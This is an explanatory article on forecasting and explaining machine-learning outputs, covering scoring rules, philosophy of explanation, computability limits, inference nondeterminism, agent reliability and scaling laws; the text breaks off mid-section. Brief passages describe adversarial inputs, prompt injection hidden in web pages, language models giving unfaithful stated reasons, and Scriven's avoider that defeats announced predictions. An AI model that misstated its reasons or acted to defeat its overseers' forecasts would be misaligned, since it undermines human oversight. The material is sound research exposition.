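# Predicting and Explaining the Outputs of Machine Learning Systems

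## What it means to predict an output and to explain it

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, image classifiers, driverless cars and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use machine learning. Since nobody wrote the rules, nobody can look up what such a system will do with a new input or why it did what it did. These are separate problems. An *ex ante prediction* is a statement about an output, made before the output exists and specific enough to turn out wrong. An *ex post explanation* is an account, given after the output appears, of what caused it.

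People can predict an output without being able to explain it, or explain it without having been able to predict it, and they may need one much more than the other. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes prediction of this kind as a research field, considers a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel. It argues that whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether someone can explain it later. An engineer who has to repair the robot might need the explanation more.

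### How a model learns and how it produces text

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*, or weights, of which the largest models have many billions. Training usually begins with random values. The training program runs the model on examples, compares each output with the right answer and computes a penalty for the difference. The average penalty is the *loss*. The program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, adjusts each parameter slightly to lower it, and repeats the process with new examples. After enough rounds, the loss is low. Engineers choose the data, the form of the function and the penalty, but not the final parameter values.

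For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" it gives 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney" and 0.05 to everything else combined. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. Here the penalty is 0.22 if that token is "Canberra" and 1.90 if it is "Sydney".

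To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. With the numbers above, about three runs in twenty will put the Australian parliament in Sydney, and the rest of the text will build on that word. The software can instead choose the most likely token every time, which removes the randomness, but it can still be difficult to predict which token that will be. Before releasing the model to real users (*deployment*), developers usually train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data (*fine-tuning*), which changes the parameters again and therefore the probabilities.

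### Four things one might predict

Suppose a bank is about to use a new language model to answer customers on its website. Its staff might forecast that the model will get 85% of a thousand test questions right. This forecast is about average performance, so unexpected right and wrong answers can cancel out. Scaling laws produce forecasts of this type. They are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss or score to its size, data or computing power.

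The staff might also forecast that the model will have a particular ability, such as being able to deal with a complaint in Hungarian. This forecast has a yes-or-no answer only once somebody has decided whether being able to means giving one good reply in ten attempts, or nine, or some other number.

The bank's lawyers will care more about the rate of a behaviour, such as how often the model tells a customer to buy a particular share. If the true rate is one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will contain no cases about nine times in ten, so a good average in testing is weak evidence about the rate.

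Finally, someone might try to predict the exact wording of a single reply to a particular customer, which is much harder. Even if a forecaster knows the most likely token at every step, and that token has a 90% chance each time, the forecaster will get a hundred-token reply entirely right only about once in 38,000 attempts.

Nobody at the bank needs to predict the exact words, and people often use such a model because they could not have written the answer themselves. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as correctness or safety that result when tasks, systems and users interact. These outcomes can range from a single reply to the state of the whole field in several years.

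An average is often too coarse for this purpose. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of its journeys. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, and B's depends on fog. Both factors matter for C and D, while the results of E and F follow no simple pattern in either. A passenger who knows only the average can't tell which journeys will fail, whichever system is driving. A passenger who can also see the road and the weather can avoid most of B's failures but very few of F's.

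### Scoring a forecast

An honest forecast of one reply is usually a probability, so a single result can hardly refute it. Forecasters need a score over many cases. A common one is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions and gets fourteen right. Ana gave the model a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, so her score is (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 20 = 0.21. Ben was certain it would get every question right, and he scores 0.30. Chloe gave it a 90% chance on ten questions, of which it got nine right, and a 50% chance on the other ten, of which it got five right. She scores 0.17.

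Ana and Chloe are both *calibrated*: among the cases to which they gave a certain probability, the event happened with that frequency. Ben is overconfident. But calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, as Ana's case shows, because she knew the average and nothing about any particular question. (Twenty questions are also far too few to establish calibration in earnest. A model with a true success rate of 60% or 80% could easily get fourteen right.)

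*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns such a score into a formal measure. The unpredictability Q of a system is the best average score that any forecaster from a given family can reach:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

Here v is what happened, p̂ is the forecast, S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score, E is the average over the situations that arise, and F_b is the family of forecasters that a budget b of data, computing power and time allows. Predictability therefore always depends on the forecaster's budget. The paper illustrates this with results from a competition in which artificial agents attempted navigation tasks. It compares four forecasters on the same agents, with lower scores indicating better forecasts. Always naming the more common outcome scored 0.453, using the overall success rate scored 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. A statistical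 model that also used the size, distance and position of the reward scored 0.154.

If the process contains real chance, a larger budget stops improving forecasts beyond a certain point. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.21, the same as Ana's. We can't tell from Ana's score alone whether she faced a coin or missed a pattern, but we can tell from Chloe's that Ana missed one, because Chloe found it. Oddly, a system that fails every time has a Q of zero, because the forecast "it will fail" is always right. The paper accepts this and asks for systems that do well on both validity and predictability.

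### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a model that screens loan applications has rejected someone, and the applicant asks why. One kind of explanation identifies the part of the input that led to the rejection, such as the line about income or the postcode. Another describes the model's internal mechanism in terms of its *activations*, the numbers it computed while processing the application. Researchers search these for *features*, patterns that stand for something a person can name, such as irregular employment. If the model is a language model, a third option is to use the reasons it states. It may have written out intermediate reasoning before its decision (a *chain of thought*), or it may produce a justification when the applicant asks for one.

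These answers can all be true at once, since a postcode in the input can act through a feature inside the model and also appear in the stated reasons. They can also conflict, as when the model writes that the income was too low but the postcode caused the refusal. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the output, rather than just sounding right. Stated reasons are especially suspect because a language model has learned from human writing what a good reason for refusing a loan looks like. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also warns that language models can mimic human explanations without giving the real reasons for their outputs.

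Many definitions of explanation in computing do not require faithfulness. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four of them, and each depends on whether the information helps its recipient understand what is being explained. An applicant could understand the story about low income even if it were unfaithful. Leue and colleagues propose that the definition also require correctness.

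The standard way to check an explanation is the *counterfactual test*, in which researchers change one thing, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If an application was rejected because of low income, the same application with a higher income should pass. If it still fails, but passes when only the postcode is changed, the stated reason was not faithful. Researchers can run the same test inside the model by overwriting an activation.

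This test needs care for three reasons. If the software samples its outputs, a single changed verdict may be due to chance, so the tester has to compare rates over many runs. If two causes, such as low income and heavy debt, were each enough to produce the verdict, removing only one won't change it, even though both contributed. And an altered application may be *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data, in which case we can learn little about ordinary cases from the model's response.

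### Are prediction and explanation the same thing?

A counterfactual test is a small prediction, since the explanation has to imply something about an output that does not exist yet. So perhaps prediction and explanation are closer than they looked. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* treats two definitions of its subject as near equivalents. In the first, a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can understand the cause of its decision. In the second, it is interpretable to the degree that a person can consistently predict its result.

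The classic case for treating explanation and prediction as equivalent is Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). In their account, an explanation is an argument whose premises state particular conditions and general laws, and whose conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow logically, the laws must be needed for the derivation, and the premises must be testable and true. Their example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Given the laws of expansion and conduction, both the drop and the rise follow.

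Somebody who knows the same premises before the thermometer goes in can use the same argument as a forecast. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what people know when they make the argument, a view called the *symmetry thesis*. On this view, an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" falls short because it gives neither the laws nor enough of the conditions to forecast the accident. Most everyday explanations of a model's output would fall short in the same way. For example, "the spam filter blocked this email because it contained the word 'urgent'" doesn't give enough information to predict the result, since many emails containing that word get past the same filter.

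The thesis came under heavy attack from the late 1950s on. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of that debate, Salmon separates two claims within the thesis: that every prediction could serve as an explanation, and that every explanation could have served as a prediction.

There are strong counterexamples to the claim that predictions explain. A sharp fall in the barometer allows people to predict a storm but does not explain it, because low air pressure causes both. Sailors before Newton could forecast the tides from the position and phase of the moon without knowing how the moon and tides were connected. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. In machine learning, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a forecaster could use the failures of other, more powerful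 systems on a task to predict that a given system will fail on it too. This may work very well, but it does not explain the given system's failure, because the other systems' failures do not cause it.

Another stock example is table salt that someone has put under a dissolving spell. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, this salt was under the spell, and so it dissolved. The argument fits Hempel and Oppenheim's pattern but doesn't explain why the salt dissolved. A counterfactual test reveals the flaw, because the salt would have dissolved without the spell.

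The claim that explanations can also serve as predictions is harder to judge. The philosopher Michael Scriven's best-known counterexample is paresis, a late form of syphilis that affects only people with untreated latent syphilis, and only about a quarter of them. If a patient develops paresis, the untreated syphilis explains it. Yet the right prediction for any patient with untreated syphilis is that they will not develop paresis. Salmon points out that the case does not apply to explanations that deduce the event from exceptionless laws, for which the claim is trivially true. It counts against extending the claim to statistical explanations, which Hempel later required to make the event highly probable.

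Scriven also argued that an explanation need not cite a law. His example was that the impact of his knee on the desk caused the inkwell to tip over, which seems to be a complete explanation but cites no law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel replied that the word "caused" implies that some law connects such knocks with such spills. Hempel may be right, but people accept the explanation without being able to state a law that would have let them predict the spill, so explaining and predicting are separate skills in practice.

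The paresis problem arises whenever a language model samples an unlikely token. Suppose the reply in the earlier example was "Sydney", which had a probability of 0.15. Under Hempel's requirement, nothing explains this reply. Salmon dropped the requirement. In his theory, someone who knows all the relevant factors and the correct probabilities understands the unlikely outcome as well as the likely one, even though the same facts would also explain "Canberra". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a third possibility, that a statistical theory explains the probabilities but not the single outcome. This seems the most natural reading for language models. Research on the model can show why "Sydney" had a 15% chance, and a random draw then selected it.

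By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the symmetry thesis. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, doesn't defend the thesis, but thinks they gave up too much along with it. She argues that the point of a scientific explanation is to help people make new, testable predictions, and that an explanation which yields none is suspect. This is a weaker demand than Hempel and Oppenheim's, and it suits machine learning better. An explanation of the refused loan need not have made the refusal predictable, but it should imply what will happen to the next application with a different postcode.

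With the thesis gone, all four combinations of prediction and explanation are possible, and machine learning offers an example of each.

| | Explained | Not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Engineers retrain a model on new data and it gets worse at its old tasks. They expect this, and they know the cause: the new loss ignores errors on the old data, so nothing holds the old parameter values in place. | A larger language model reaches about the loss that a scaling law gave for it. Researchers do not agree on why the curve has the shape it has. |
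| Not predicted | An image classifier does well in tests and then fails on new pictures. Inspection shows that it relied on an incidental mark in the test pictures. | A chatbot invents a court case in the middle of an otherwise correct answer. Nobody foresaw it, and nobody can say why it was that case. |

A phenomenon that people can predict but not explain can later be explained, as the tides were when Newton supplied the causal connection that sailors had lacked. An explanation also changes how widely we can predict. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that deep learning has dependable regularities, such as the gains from more computing power and the loss of old skills in retraining, but finds that they typically hold only in closely related settings. By contrast, the gravity that acts on the earth's surface also keeps the moon in its orbit. A forecaster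 who has fitted a curve to past models but can't explain its cause has little basis for predicting how a different kind of model will behave.

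## Why a fully known program can still be hard to foresee

Some developers publish all the parameters of their language models, but nobody can tell from reading them how a model will reply to a new question without running it. An exact copy, given the same input, random draws and arithmetic, will produce the same reply, and if the copy runs first, its reply counts as an ex ante prediction. But this prediction takes as much computation as the output itself and covers only one input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of twenty tokens, too many to try. Forecasters lack a way to predict a reply with less computation than running the model, or to predict the replies to many inputs at once.

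### What Turing and Rice proved

In 1937 Alan Turing published a proof that no general method can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program settles this only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

Suppose someone had a checker that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so the checker is wrong about Contrary.

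Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing an insult. To find out whether a program stops, we could write a new program that runs the old one silently and then prints an insult. The new program prints an insult exactly when the old one stops, so a method that could always tell whether a program prints an insult would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's code, such as whether it contains a certain word.

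Both results rule out a single method that answers correctly for every possible program. They still allow correct predictions about particular programs or restricted classes of programs, as well as methods that sometimes answer "don't know" or err in only one direction. For example, a checker that flags every program with a print instruction will catch every program that prints an insult but raise many false alarms.

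If a language model's prompts and replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many of each, and computing each token takes a fixed number of arithmetic operations. In principle, someone could list every prompt with the probability of every reply and check the list for insults. The theorems therefore don't make a model on its own unpredictable, but the list would be far too long to compute. They apply more directly to an *agent*, a model that takes many steps on a task using tools such as a browser or a code runner. Real agents have limited time and memory, but an agent with unlimited amounts of both could run any program, so predicting what it will eventually do would include solving the halting problem.

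In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) tries to derive a further limit by combining such results with chaos, the rapid growth of small errors that also limits weather forecasts. An error of size ε that grows as Cεe^(λt) reaches a tolerance δ after a time of about (1/λ) log(δ/Cε), which is the prediction horizon. Ganguly argues that no agent can compute its own horizon for arbitrary environments of this kind. The proof is only a sketch, and it depends on the environments being arbitrary. If C and λ are known for a particular environment, the formula puts a limit on the horizon there.

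### Irreducible systems and coarse predictions

Even when a program is certain to stop, there may be no quicker way to get its result than to run it. Compound interest has a shortcut. To find what a deposit at 3% is worth after a hundred years, we can multiply it by 1.03^100 without calculating the balance for each year in between. A process is *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps takes a million steps of work. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes in nature are the reason complex systems are so hard to model.

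Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values can combine in eight ways, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules quickly settle down, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complicated ones are irreducible.

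Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that knowing the state of every cell is rarely necessary. They group cells into blocks, replace each block with a single symbol, and look for a simpler rule that predicts the symbols. Running the original system and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as simplifying first and then running the new rule.

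Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld group its cells in threes and write 1 for a block if all three cells are 1, and 0 otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Any unbroken run of 1s therefore loses one block at each end per step. A run of nine blocks disappears after five steps, or fifteen steps of the original system. We can work this out without simulating anything, although we still don't know what the individual cells will do.

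They found such a simplification for 240 of the 256 rules, and do not know whether the other sixteen cannot be simplified or only need more computing power. This is weaker evidence for predictability than it may seem, because the simplified rule can be as complicated as the original. Rule 146 may also not be irreducible. The only one of the 256 rules known to be irreducible is rule 110, which can imitate any computer. The easy prediction they found for it, that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row, is trivial. Their result shows that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but it does not show that we will care about those features.

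The air in an office is a better example. Each of its roughly 10^25 molecules follows a chaotic path that nobody can predict beyond a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) points out, yet the air's pressure is easy to predict. Whether a language model's replies are irreducible is an open question. Even if they are, the bank in the earlier example needs only a coarse prediction, such as whether an answer will be correct.

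### Randomness and server arithmetic

In practice, a copy often doesn't reproduce the output, although the discussion so far assumed it would. The most obvious reason is random sampling. Many services let users control the randomness with a setting called *temperature*. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. In the earlier example, "Canberra" was about five times as likely as "Sydney". At a temperature of 0.5, it would be about 28 times as likely. By convention, a temperature of 0 means the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

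Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface returns an error if a user tries to set it for a reasoning model, and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. Two identical requests to the DeepSeek model at temperature 0 gave the same final answer with different derivations. Where a service allows it, a user can instead fix the *seed*, the number the software uses to generate its random draws. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable but does not remove variation in the arithmetic.

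Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,230, it rounds 1,238 to 1,240.

Outputs can vary at temperature 0 because servers process requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the software chooses the order of addition partly by the size of the batch. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this cause and shows that a popular explanation, that the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times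 on a GPU gave identical results.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. This change slows processing. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

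Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares 32,640 token choices made by a small model when it processed one text at a time and when it processed 32 together. Only 62 choices (0.19%) changed, and in every case the top two scores had been very close. But one changed token alters the input for all later ones, and at a rate of 0.19% per token, about 43% of 300-token replies would change somewhere. In the paper's separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of replies differed.

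The consequences can be large for models that write long chains of thought. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics with twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. The standard deviation of its score across the twelve was about 9 percentage points. When they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which keep fewer digits, the standard deviation fell to zero.

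Commercial models can also give different responses to the same prompt. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 prompts to fourteen commercial deployments, five times on each of two days in October 2026. Each prompt asked whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a particular requirement. Responses from every deployment varied, and twelve deployments changed at least one verdict. On the first day, through their makers' own interfaces, GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 6 of the 70 prompts and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11. When asked whether a study had used enough meters and measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

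Random sampling probably explains some of this, since eight of the fourteen deployments did not allow a temperature of 0. Suzuki isolated the effect of batching by testing an open model, Gemma 4 31B, with eight simultaneous senders. Every repetition was identical when the arithmetic did not depend on batch size, but with ordinary arithmetic the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5. Runs with the batch-independent arithmetic took 18% longer.

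This kind of variation is therefore an engineering choice, not a fundamental limit on prediction, although removing it also requires keeping the hardware the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that outputs can still differ between types of GPU. Removing the variation lets a trial run reliably predict a later run on the same input, but it doesn't help predict the output for an untried input.

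### Rewording and adversarial inputs

A small change to the input can also change the output, even on a perfectly repeatable server. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" make the same request, but they are different sequences of tokens, and nearly every activation in the model differs between them. Training pushes the model to treat the two alike only so far as this lowers the loss on the training examples. A difference in the last digit can reverse a near-tie between scores, and a rewording usually moves the scores much further, so it can reverse a larger gap.

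Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure an agent's robustness to rewording by dividing its success rate on reworded tasks by its rate on the originals, capping the result at 1. This ratio misses changes that cancel out. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and rewording makes it fail ten of those but succeed on ten others, it still scores 1 although twenty results have changed. Their overall reliability score combines robustness to rewording with robustness to other changes, consistency between runs, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released over 24 months, this score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more.

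An *adversarial input* is one designed to make a model fail. In the textbook example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" after an attacker adds a pattern too faint for people to see. Attackers who have the model's parameters can find such a pattern with the same mathematics used in training, except that they calculate the effect of slightly changing each pixel instead of each parameter.

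Many tiny changes can add up because a picture contains so many numbers. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, has about 150,000. Suppose the classifier's preference for "panda" over "gibbon" is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. (Real classifiers are more complicated, but they behave roughly like this for very small changes.) Changing every value by 0.01, each in the direction that favours "gibbon", shifts the preference by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 0.04.

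A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker. Forecasts based on ordinary use can fail in the same way. If one prompt in a million makes a chatbot reveal private data, ordinary customers may rarely trigger the failure, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read (*prompt injection*). Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements, so a high score on their scale would not be evidence that a system is safe from attack.

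### How differences grow over many steps

Suppose two runs of the same agent have a 99% chance of choosing the same action at each step, as long as they have agreed so far. The chance that they agree on every step is just under half after 69 steps, and after 100 steps it is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The calculation changes if some tasks are more predictable than others. If runs always agree on half of the tasks and agree 98% of the time per step on the other half, average agreement per step is still 99%, but the chance of full agreement over 100 steps is about 57%. Independence also fails when one cause affects many steps. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may make twenty wrong choices as a result. Different actions can also lead to the same result, because an agent can correct an error or reach the same solution by another route.

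Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve coding-agent set-ups ten times each on 500 software problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. A set-up's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that operate office software. Results varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where there are more decisions and more chances for an early difference to grow.

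One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of being solved and attempts were independent, then over five attempts the agent would solve about 0.5% of problems every time and 88% at least once. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. The agent could solve some problems almost every time and others almost never, so a forecaster who can tell which are which will make better predictions than one who uses only the average.

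### When the system learns of the prediction

These obstacles arise even when the system doesn't know that anyone has made a forecast. Michael Scriven thought that such knowledge creates a further limit. People often defeat predictions about themselves. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a driver who seems likely to crash, which leads the driver to take more care. A forecaster can normally avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, but Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that secrecy will not always help, because the person may be able to work out the forecast.

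In Scriven's argument, a person called the avoider must choose between two or more options and wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. The avoider knows everything the predictor relies on and has time to calculate what follows from it. Suppose this information correctly implies that the avoider will choose option A. The avoider works this out and chooses something else, so the information did not correctly imply A. The same goes for every other option, so the information must imply either a false prediction or none. Contrary defeats the halting checker in much the same way.

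Forecasting the opposite wouldn't help the predictor, because the avoider would work out the final forecast, however many times the predictor had reversed it. Scriven adds that it would be easy to program a computer to behave like the avoider.

An announced forecast can still be right if people's reaction to it leads to the result it names. Scriven discusses the economist Herbert Simon's proof of this for elections. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be 66% minus a fifth of the share the pollster announces. If the pollster announces 55%, the candidate gets 66 − 11 = 55%. Scriven objects that voters may not react so smoothly. If many supporters desert a candidate as soon as a forecast shows a win, the pollster may have no correct figure to announce.

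Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, attack a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument, which they call the Compatibility Premise. Scriven needs a predictor with enough computing capacity to finish the forecast, since otherwise the failure shows only that this predictor was too weak. He also needs an avoider with enough capacity to finish duplicating that forecast. The premise is that both can exist together. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more one can calculate, the more the other has to.

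Suppose the avoider has time for 1,000 steps of calculation. A predictor with time for a million could perhaps follow all 1,000, see that the avoider will run out of time, and work out what it will then choose. If their limits were swapped, the avoider could work out the prediction and choose something else. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that both could ever have enough time at once. They also consider an avoider with no limit, who delays the choice until the calculation is finished. But the predictor could also have no limit, so both might calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

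They grant that for any predictor there could be an avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that some avoider could defeat every possible predictor, and their objection seems to refute this. The remaining limit depends on the resources of both predictor and avoider, much as the measure of unpredictability in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* depends on the forecaster's budget. A developer who can run a private copy of a model for longer than the model itself will run has a large advantage, as long as the model does not receive the forecast.

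Scriven thought that a choice nobody could have predicted can still have an exact explanation. The avoider's choice has a cause, which we can discover afterwards. If the avoider is a computer that records its calculations, an investigator can see which forecast it reconstructed and how it then picked a different option.

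## Predicting performance from model size and training data

A language model's average performance is much easier to predict than its individual replies, and forecasters have had the most success predicting its loss. Before paying for a very large training run, a developer can train many small models, fit a scaling law that describes how their loss falls as model size and training data increase, and extrapolate it to the large model.

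### Fitting a scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from the company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fitting the formula gives the values of E, A, B, α and β. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what comes after "My favourite colour is". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data.

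The fitting software starts with a guess for the five numbers, calculates the formula's loss for each small model, and adjusts the numbers to bring these losses closer to the measured ones. It compares the logarithms of the losses, so a 1% miss counts equally at high and low losses, and it limits the influence of large misses, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so Hoffmann and colleagues started it from 4,500 guesses and kept the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the approach as still widely used.

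The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To get a forecast for a large model, we put in its size and data. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

- Size: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083
- Data: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163
- Loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 14%. Lowering the loss further takes large increases in scale, since halving the size term requires about 7.7 times as many parameters and halving the data term requires about 12 times as much data.

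With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must also be trained on less data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to calculate how to adjust its parameters. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much computation as Chinchilla. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. From this fit and two simpler methods, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a smaller model with more data would do better, and they built Chinchilla to test this. It beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

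The coefficients were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and repeated the fit, which gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. DeepMind's software had stopped searching for the best fit too early. The original paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set.

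Two fits can agree closely near the data and still imply different training choices. For Chinchilla, the new coefficients predict a loss of 1.97 and the old ones 1.94. With unlimited parameters and data, the predictions are 1.82 and 1.69. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the new coefficients imply an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio DeepMind used, while the old ones imply about 70.

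The shape of the formula is also an assumption. Hoffmann and colleagues got different forecasts from trends fitted to their smallest models than from trends fitted to their larger ones. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the formula was not flexible enough for models trained on far more data per parameter than usual.

### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI made the most famous forecast of this kind, for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a simpler formula, L = aC^b + c, where C is the amount of training computation. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

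The report describes the forecast as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error. OpenAI also kept the model's size and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, based on the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. They left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered their forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were good except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. Another test, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Models had been getting worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extending the curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

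### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

Even a perfect forecast of the loss may reveal little about a particular ability, because the loss averages over all kinds of text. Suppose the answers to arithmetic problems make up one token in 10,000. If the probability a model assigns to each of these tokens rises from 10% to 90%, the model goes from very bad to fairly good at arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002.

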